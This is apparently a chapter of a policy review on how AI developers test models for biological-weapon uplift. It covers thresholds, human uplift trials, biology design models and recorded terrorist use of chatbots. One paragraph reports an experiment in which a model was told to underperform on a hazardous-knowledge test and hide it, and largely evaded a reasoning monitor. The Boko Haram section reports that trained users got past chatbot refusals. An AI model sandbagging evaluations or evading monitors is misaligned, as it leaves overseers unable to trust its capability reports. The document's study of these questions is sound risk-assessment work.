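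The choice of threshold matters at least as much. Both companies use data from Dyno to test whether a model can predict if altered shells of a harmless virus commonly used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Anthropic's threshold is the score of ESM-2, a freely available model of proteins, and Mythos 5.1 beat it. OpenAI gives its model 5,000 worked examples and sets a threshold of 0.60, about twice ESM-2's score of 0.288. Astra scored well above ESM-2 but below OpenAI's threshold. The two versions of the test differ too much for a direct comparison of the models, but a developer clearly has a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a worrying score. OpenAI calls its thresholds for novel weapons preliminary. It based them on internal discussion and, for the three newest tests, a survey of 14 outside experts.

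SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra independently, with OpenAI's blocking classifiers switched off. Astra scored 57.8 percent on the VCT questions it did not refuse, the highest VCT score SecureBio had recorded so far. On a test about pathogens that could serve as weapons, Astra scored 65.9 percent, slightly below the 66.5 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had found Sol highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks, with record scores on three. These tests may be becoming less able to distinguish between top models.

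### From scores to verdicts

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two ways of drawing conclusions from tests like these. A developer can compare a new model with an older one whose risk it has already judged, or it can test for a bottleneck, an ability without which an attacker would probably fail. If the model lacks that ability, the developer can argue that the risk is low. Finding the ability rules out that argument but does not show that the risk is high.

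A virology examination can rule out a danger when a model fails, but a pass does not show that the model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 models in 100 could help a novice make a weapon. All 10 pass the examination, and so do 60 of the 90 harmless ones. Any model that fails is therefore harmless, while a model that passes has a 1 in 7 chance of being dangerous, only slightly more than the 1 in 10 chance before the examination. Once every new model passes, the result no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

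Anthropic and OpenAI both reached this position in 2025. In May, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 concluded that the company could not rule out significant help with known weapons from Opus 4. Anthropic therefore released that model under its third safety level, although Opus 4's result in a trial with people was 2.53 times the control group's, below the mark of 2.8 for stronger safeguards. In July, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse and run programs, as High in biology and chemistry. It stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

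These verdicts largely carried over to later models. Anthropic has required the stronger safeguards for every model at least as generally capable as Opus 4. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it was reserving the expensive trials for weaker models whose status was in doubt. The trial result it listed for Claude Opus 4.6 came from Opus 4. This saves effort without reducing protection, but a verdict on a 2026 model may rest on doubts about a 2025 one.

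By September 2026, the developers' wording was in places firmer than the evidence. Anthropic states in its summary for Mythos 5.1 that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but in the detailed section it says that it treats the model this way conservatively and that test results suggest the model may cross the threshold. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High. It also treated Astra as High, as a precaution, after the model scored above the marks set for three of the four tests on known weapons. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three tests because models now score too well for them to be informative, and it says laboratory trials with people could still change the conclusion. Anthropic did not treat Claude Sonnet 5 the same way as Mythos 5.1, because it judged that Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

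Both companies concluded that their models fell short on novel weapons. Astra missed all four of OpenAI's pass marks. Mythos 5.1 met Anthropic's pass marks, but Anthropic based its conclusion on specialists' complaints about the model's weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and unreliable estimates. One exercise on a crop disease counts against Anthropic's conclusion, because graders could not reliably tell specialist teams' plans from those of general biologists when both had the model's help. Anthropic also concedes that it is somewhat less confident because of flaws in the helpful-only version.

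The closest call came in June, when Anthropic judged in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not meet CB-2, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The two statements are compatible only because the CB-2 wording that Anthropic adopted in May requires a model to replace scarce experts. The previous wording, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, required only that a model could "significantly help" such attackers. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of policy changes, records that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification.

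Mythos 5 gave enough help that it would have been hard to argue it fell below the threshold as previously worded. The new wording could exclude a model that makes a skilled team much faster, as long as it doesn't replace anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that path. In July, Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5, like Mythos 5, as CB-1 but not CB-2, and justified its choice of safeguards by comparing the two models' risk.

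Low scores are also weaker evidence of safety than they used to be. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy dropped from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that its biology scores are false. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret, and ruling out a danger depends on low scores reflecting what the model can do.

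### The objection to proxies

Every test described so far is a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for making and releasing a weapon. Critics object that relying on proxies lets a developer put off a verdict indefinitely. Concluding that a model has crossed a threshold would require evidence about the whole process, which no test covers, whereas one missing or doubtful ability is enough to conclude that it has not. When a model passes a test, the developer can call the test insufficient or retire it as too easy. This can bias verdicts towards "not crossed" even when the developer acts in good faith.

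Developers can reply that the only conclusive test would be to have someone make a biological weapon with the model's help. That would be unethical and would violate international law. Anthropic acknowledges that, because it relies on proxy tests, it is uncertain how much a model would help a real attacker.

The reply justifies using proxies, but not waiting until the results are in to decide what they mean. A developer could announce in advance which combination of results would lead it to treat a threshold as crossed, such as a given score on the design tasks and a given rating from a panel of a stated size. OpenAI comes closer to this than Anthropic, because it compares each result with a mark and counts how many marks the model has passed. However, it expects to change the marks for novel weapons as it learns more. Anthropic's marks show only that a result is "notable", and passing them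 has no automatic consequence.

The objection is less serious here because safeguards didn't depend entirely on the verdicts. Anthropic restricted access to advanced biology help from Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it had judged both to be below CB-2. But that was Anthropic's own choice, and another company with the same results could have chosen differently.

### AI models built for biology

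Some AI models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict how a biological sequence will behave or write new ones, much as a language model writes sentences. They can't explain a procedure or hold a conversation.

In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, reported the first complete virus genomes written by a genome language model. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues used a model called Evo to propose new versions of a small, well-studied virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

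The work showed that an AI model can write a whole working genome, which is more than adjusting a single protein. It did not show that a model can do this for a virus that infects people. The team used one of the simplest known viruses as a template and had the skill and equipment to build and test hundreds of candidates, about 95 percent of which failed. An attacker would need the same skills and would also have to find out whether a design was dangerous to people, which can't be determined by computer.

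Some scientists, including the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, nevertheless see more danger in design models than in chatbots. The argument is that a chatbot mostly gives people known information they lack, and at worst helps a novice with a pathogen that already exists. Doctors and laboratories may already have tests, vaccines or treatments for that pathogen. A design model could produce something nobody has prepared for, and companies that screen DNA orders against known pathogens might not recognise it.

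How convincing this is depends on the attacker. A lone beginner would struggle to grow even a known organism, so a chatbot's explanations would help them more than a new sequence. A state programme or another well-equipped team already has people who can do the laboratory work, so it could make more use of new designs. Specialised models therefore matter mainly for CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level, where the possible harm is greatest and the tests are least developed.

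General models can also operate specialised ones, which is making the line between the two less clear. For the test on the evolution of a bacterial virus, OpenAI gave Astra access to several families of biology models, including Evo, but it still fell far short of the threshold. SecureBio's results were more worrying. When it asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, withholding a hazardous design model will offer less protection when the laboratory publishes its methods.

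Corporate risk catalogues cover specialised biology models only indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their general models can do similar design work, and their thresholds for novel weapons are broad enough to include it. Other thresholds fit specialised models badly, such as Amazon's, which describes "expert-level, interactive instruction" that a model producing only DNA sequences does not give. A bigger gap is that a framework binds only the company that wrote it, while universities, research institutes and small firms build many of the biology models. Some, including ESM-2, are open-weight and remain available whatever OpenAI or Anthropic decides about its own systems.

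## Controlled trials with people

Testing a model by itself shows what information it can provide, but not how much of that information a person could use. Researchers measure this by giving people the same task with and without a model. OpenAI's red teamers did this informally with GPT-4 in 2023. Later researchers ran controlled trials, mostly of written work and occasionally of laboratory work.

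### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers give one group of participants a language model and the internet, and a control group the internet alone. Random assignment should make talent and motivation about equal in both groups, so the difference in results is the uplift. The uplift can look large or small depending on how researchers express it. If 5 people in 100 succeed without the model and 10 in 100 with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of two.

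In the most ambitious version, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, novices try to carry out a harmless imitation of the main steps of an attack, with or without a model. Unlike a bottleneck test, a threat simulation can be useful even if experts have wrongly guessed which ability attackers lack. The Forum considers studies with people better evidence of real-world risk than automated tests, but the studies take much longer.

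A trial that ends with a written plan takes days and needs no laboratory, but it can't show whether the participant could carry out the plan.

### Written plans and work at a computer

Two early studies, published in January 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people of varying expertise plan a biological attack. Some used only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the results are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the safeguards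 removed.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant. The biologists gained more than the students on both measures, which is at odds with frameworks that concentrate on novices, but the groups were too small to establish a pattern.

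Anthropic's trial had more influence on a release decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group used basic internet resources, and another also used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. Of seven developers, the Institute credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind, evidently not counting OpenAI's study from the year before.

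In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4, the control group scored 25 percent on average and the group with the model scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set in advance. However, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 percent, which is within the range of 50 to 76 percent, and the control group's score was also uncertain. The trial was too small to show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold, so Anthropic had good reason to adopt stronger safeguards anyway.

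A larger study of computer work found a clearer effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered knowledge questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer design and coding tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

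Access to models from the first half of 2025 multiplied average accuracy by about three and a half, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 percent with the models and 5 percent without them, while experts using only the internet scored 22 percent.

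These results are strong evidence that a novice with a model can answer difficult biology questions, though the findings on knowledge questions come from only ten people. One result also suggests that much of the benefit came from finding information. When the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for a virology design task, the control group scored 58 percent and the group with models scored 53 percent, which is no real difference.

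### Why 2.53 times the score is not 2.53 times the risk

Deloitte's graders gave points for each part of a plan, but an attack needs every essential part to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has ten essential steps and its author gets each one right 25 percent of the time. All ten will be right about once in a million attempts. At 63 percent per step, all ten will be right about once in a hundred attempts. The score is then 2.5 times as high, but the chance of getting every step right is about ten thousand times as high.

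Conversely, if a model helps with nine steps but always gets the tenth wrong, the score rises while the chance of success stays at zero. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that even the best plan from a trial with an earlier model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A ratio of scores can't distinguish between these cases.

The ratio also depends on the control group's score. A perfect plan would score four times as high as a control group at 25 percent, but only 2.5 times as high as one at 40 percent, which is below Anthropic's threshold. Better search engines or more skilled participants could therefore make a model look safer even if the model hasn't changed.

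Even a real increase in the number of people who can make a weapon would not raise the risk of an attack proportionally. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine that novices' success rate in the laboratory rose tenfold, from 5% to 50%. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only a little more than fourfold.

### Trials with trained biologists in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial whose participants were biologists trained to doctoral level but without experience of bioweapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult but published virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point scale and separately counted how many of 18 critical failures it contained, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

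Six participants, the control group, had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of the newer Claude Mythos Preview without its usual refusals. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the control group's and contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 in those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. The best protocols still contained two critical failures, so none would have worked as written.

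This result shows more directly than the acquisition trial that a better score doesn't have to mean success. Going from 6.6 fatal mistakes to 4.3 improves the document, but the chance that it works is still zero. However, an attacker who discovered a mistake in the laboratory could go back to the model for help, which this trial didn't allow. On the other hand, Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect protocol for this virus would be hard for experts to carry out.

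Small differences between models in such trials are unreliable. In an earlier round, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than biologists using its successor, Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 group had spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and each group had only ten people.

Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without a human partner, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the protocols biologists wrote with its help. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49 percent alone, and novices with access to models scored 25 percent. A trial with people therefore measures the model's ability together with the user's skill at drawing on it, and that skill could improve even if the model stayed the same.

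Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. All ten had the model, so the exercise, which Anthropic called an uplift trial, could measure the quality of the plans but not how much the model had contributed. Graders judged that no plan was both heavily assisted by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

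Trials with experts matter most for novel weapons, where Anthropic is mainly concerned about teams with expert backing rather than novices. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to expand its evaluations with people and work with outside organisations to develop new tests for CB-2. Righetti argued in an essay for METR (2026) that trials with experts will be much harder to run than trials with novices. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

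### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They describe earlier laboratory studies of this kind as rare and either very short or limited to about ten people. Their trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions.

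About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines.

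The five tasks used harmless materials and together imitated the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were told the goal of each task but got no instructions and no help from staff. They chose their own materials from a list that included useless ones, and could try as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

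The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 people in the control group (6.6 percent). If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

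### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks, and they chose the number of participants to detect a difference of that size. The tasks proved much harder than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested, and far fewer participants succeeded.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and the trial would have had a 36 percent chance of detecting the change. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent. The trial would have needed roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as it had, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

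The trial makes very large effects unlikely. A standard 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to about 7 points better. In a GovAI risk model, Righetti assumed that AI would enable an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus. The trial's tasks differed from making influenza, but it is the closest measurement available, and it found no sign that mid-2025 models had such an effect on novices within eight weeks.

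### Progress on individual tasks

The models appeared more helpful on individual tasks, as people with models had higher success rates on four of the five. The largest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, which was a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

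A significant result on one of several tasks, in one of two analyses, is not strong evidence, particularly as the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. But Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them more people succeeded with models than without. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the work differently. Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because someone who is ahead at the first step is likely to be ahead at the second.

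The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which used more of the data than the main comparison. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect is positive. However, they added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also estimates the effect on single tasks, while an attacker would need to complete all of them.

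Records of how people used the models help explain the modest effect. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. During the trial, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

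Novices may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of unhealthy cells could help a model find the problem. Hong and colleagues suggest that better training might have improved their results. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

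The control group's results are also relevant to the dispute over tacit knowledge. More than half of its members learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or AI, and five people completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some of the skills that slowed weapons programmes may be easier to learn from videos than experts assume, and if so, a model would help less.

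### The designs compared

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 36 people of mixed expertise | Plan a biological attack | Two models from 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Written answers about creating a biological threat | GPT-4 | Gains of less than 1 point in 10, not significant |
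| Anthropic (2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Plan how to acquire a bioweapon, up to two days | Claude Opus 4 | Score of 63% with the model, 25% without |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | Biology questions, design and coding, up to 13 hours | Several from early to mid-2025 | About 17% correct with models, 5% without |
| Anthropic (2026) | 28 biologists trained to doctoral level | Write a virus protocol, 16 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Better than control with Mythos Preview, but no workable protocol |
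| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks, eight weeks | Several from mid-2025 | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |

The largest measured gains come from work on paper or at a computer. The Zhang and Hong studies both tested novices with models of the same generation, so the age of the models can't explain why their results differ. The kind of work is a more likely explanation. A model can answer a written question directly, but in the laboratory the user has to recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand.

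### Why both sides cite the laboratory trial

Models that outperformed virologists in examinations did not measurably help novices finish the work, which surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict the result. People who think the danger is exaggerated can cite this finding. Those who are worried can reply that few participants succeeded, that the novices with models were ahead on nearly every step, and that the models tested were old. OpenAI and Google released or updated models during 2025 faster than any such trial could follow, and four new frontier models appeared while this one was running.

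Righetti, who helped lead the trial, accepts part of each argument in his essay for METR. He thinks the result shows the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from exam scores. He also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do in practice, because people take time to learn to use them and other developers take months to build tools around them.

The data support a narrow version of the sceptical reading. In mid-2025, access to a leading model did not enable most novices, or even a large minority, to complete this work alone in eight weeks. Even allowing for chance, the true success rate with models was probably no higher than about one in eight. The data don't rule out that the models helped, and they fit a modest benefit somewhat better than none.

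Either reading is weak evidence about a real attacker. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they tested the tasks separately, which made the work easier than a real project. But the participants were paid students who had to work alone and only during the sessions, whereas an attacker might have colleagues, more time and a stronger reason to persist. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

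The result is also becoming less relevant to current models, and researchers would have to repeat the trial before applying it to them. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected only a small change. They predicted that 7 percent of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models have often improved on examinations faster than forecasters expected, so these predictions are a weak reason for confidence.

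Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from individual product launches, and using them to check what the results of faster tests mean. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than his estimate for LAB-Bench, and adding another model to a trial costs little once participants have been recruited. He considers finding skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since four people had worked on this trial for more than a year. His schedule assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release if a trial reveals a problem, which is not possible with an open-weight model.

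## Recorded use of AI by terrorists and violent individuals

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of language models on students who had no wish to hurt anyone. Police statements, court papers and interviews with former fighters show that terrorists and lone attackers have used chatbots for propaganda, planning, explosives and battlefield tactics. Only one of the public cases below involves a chemical or biological weapon, and it is an allegation about preparation, not an attack.

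For each case, it matters whether the attacker used AI at all, whether it helped more than a search engine would have, and whether the attacker could have caused mass casualties. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major attack as one that causes at least fifty deaths or serious injuries, because some AI laws contain similar figures. That is a low threshold for mass casualties. OpenAI's framework calls harm severe only when it reaches thousands of people.

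### Lone attackers

On 1 January 2025 a serving American special-forces soldier blew up a rented vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police announced within a week that he had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing, and the sheriff called it the first such case he knew of in the United States. The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors extremist media, includes the case in a survey that United with Israel summarises. His use of AI is well established, but its value to him is doubtful. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but a soldier with his training would also have known how to find the information elsewhere.

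The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 is better documented. According to the affidavit summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested*, Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to the clinic and died when he detonated it. CBS News reported that four other people were injured. According to the Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti life ideology charged*, prosecutors cite records from an AI chat application in which Bartkus researched powerful explosives. He did this in late January, three days before an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, arrived to stay for about two weeks. The two men ran experiments in the garage during that stay.

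The same investigation gives reasons to doubt that Bartkus needed the chatbot. Prosecutors accused Park of supplying the materials, and investigators searching Park's home found a recipe similar to that of a notorious earlier bombing, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Washington man supplied chemicals used in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*. Bartkus had a partner, a supplier and time to practise, and quite possibly had written instructions from elsewhere. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no trial will establish which of these mattered. The bomb was conventional, though it might have killed many people in other circumstances.

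In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six. He alleges that ChatGPT advised the suspect on preparing the attack, including the choice of ammunition, according to The Insider's *Чат-боты OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI и Google выдали аудиторам Конгресса США сведения*. The allegation comes from a prosecutor who is investigating the company. Even if it is accurate, people can also get answers to questions about ammunition from shops, hobbyists and ordinary websites.

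In other cases, people used chatbots for writing or conversation rather than technical advice. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that a pupil in the Finnish town of Pirkkala wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT before stabbing schoolmates in 2025. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had discussed the plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Mediafax's *Inteligența Artificială va fi următoarea armă a extremiștilor* reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, treats Chail's case as a documented warning.

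The comparison with a search engine doesn't fit Chail's case, because a search engine does not express affection or approve of a plan. In the formula for expected harm, a companion chatbot might raise the number of attempts without making anyone more capable, an effect that capability thresholds for weapons do not measure.

The deadliest case in MEMRI's survey is an example of people using the label "AI" loosely. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 used Meta's AI-enabled smart glasses to prepare. The FBI said he filmed the street with them, which he could have done with any small camera.

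### The ricin allegation in India

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat announced the arrest of a doctor accused of preparing ricin, a poison, for a terrorist attack. In an interview, Casper cites India as a place where people have consulted AI models about harmful compounds such as ricin. He connects this with the attack at the Red Fort in Delhi, which happened the day after the announcement. The two cases began as separate investigations and may have been conflated in the interview.

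Casper infers that "some amount of capability is there", although he adds that nobody knows how much. This case does not support that inference, because a question about ricin is only evidence of interest in the poison, and it is unclear what the models answered or whether the answers helped. People were trying to make ricin long before chatbots existed, and because it does not spread from person to person, a small quantity would be better suited to murdering individuals than to mass killing.

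### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria with two rival factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of how both factions use AI. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026. She had studied the group for almost a decade and credits the trust built in that time for people's willingness to talk, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

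The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said they used these tools before attacks to identify captured hardware, fix weapons and improve explosives, during operations to adjust tactics, and afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session brought together about 30 to 50 people. Both factions set up specialist AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts each unit at five to 20 members. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit, which sent back answers.

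This differs from the usual account of extremists using AI to make posters and videos. A group that assigns staff, pays for subscriptions and controls access evidently finds the tool useful. The group can also keep the skill when a trained member dies or defects, whereas a lone attacker's knowledge is usually lost after the attack.

The former members reported practical gains from AI. One said that explosions became larger after the group consulted it. Another said that after an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, AI helped the group learn that smaller units sometimes work better. The group might have learned this from the losses alone. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

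The foreign trainers also make it hard to isolate the effect of AI. Juelich observes that knowledge of AI spreads along the same routes as weapons skills and battlefield tactics long have. If the trainers who taught commanders to use chatbots also passed on better explosives or tactics, former members could easily credit the chatbot with an improvement that came from the trainers. Comparing camps that had the same trainers but different access to AI would help, but probably nobody will be able to do this.

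Still, the group probably got more than a search engine would have given it. Members asked follow-up questions about their own equipment and failed operations, which a search engine can't answer directly. They also worked in a region where experienced weapons specialists and good teachers must be scarce. The tacit-knowledge argument is weaker here than in biology, since people can often put a weapon's fault or the course of a failed attack into words.

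All of this evidence comes from former members of the group. They may have exaggerated to interest a researcher, or remembered the new tool better than the old methods. Members of two hostile factions gave matching accounts, so it is unlikely that they made the whole story up, and the companies could check parts of it against their own records. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. The two accounts may differ because outsiders mostly see what a group publishes, while Juelich asked about work inside the camps.

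The study is also limited to older systems. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement lasted until 2024. Former members said that the chatbots' refusals were manageable and that trained users could get past them. This is strong evidence that the safeguards of the time did not reliably stop an organised group. Juelich did not test the latest safeguards, and a 2024 model could also give much less help than one from late 2026.

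Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group's recorded use of AI was entirely conventional. Their openness is relevant to the number of people who would try, Righetti's most uncertain factor. But saying in an interview that they would accept such a weapon is very different from starting to develop one, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Kind of use | Did the attacker use AI? | More help than a search engine? | Were mass casualties within reach? |
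|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Encouragement | Yes | Not comparable | No |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Planning, conventional weapon | Yes, according to police | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | Reconnaissance | Only AI-enabled glasses | No | Yes, without help from AI |
| Florida State University, 2025 | Planning, conventional weapon | Yes, according to the state's attorney general | Doubtful | Unlikely |
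| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Conventional weapon | Yes, according to chat records | Unclear | Possibly, with a conventional bomb |
| Pirkkala, 2025 | Propaganda | Yes | For writing only | No |
| India, November 2025 | CBRN | Alleged | Unclear | No sign of it |
| Boko Haram, from 2023 | Planning, conventional weapons | Yes, according to former members | Probably, by an unknown amount | Yes, with conventional weapons |

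The table understates propaganda, the most documented use, because most of it never leads to an identifiable attack. MEMRI's survey covers three years of experiments in which groups including Islamic State, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and Hamas made audio, posters and videos. Staff at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that they had seen extremists exchange prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The Middlebury researchers who tested GPT-2 in 2019 expected this kind of misuse.

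There is less evidence on planning and conventional weapons, but it is growing, and most of the detail comes from Juelich's study. Anthropic's threat report adds the case of a weapons cell in Yemen (see "States as weapon makers, thieves of models and customers"). There is little evidence on CBRN weapons beyond the Indian allegation. More generally, terrorists since 2001 have experimented only with crude versions of these weapons, of low lethality, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*.

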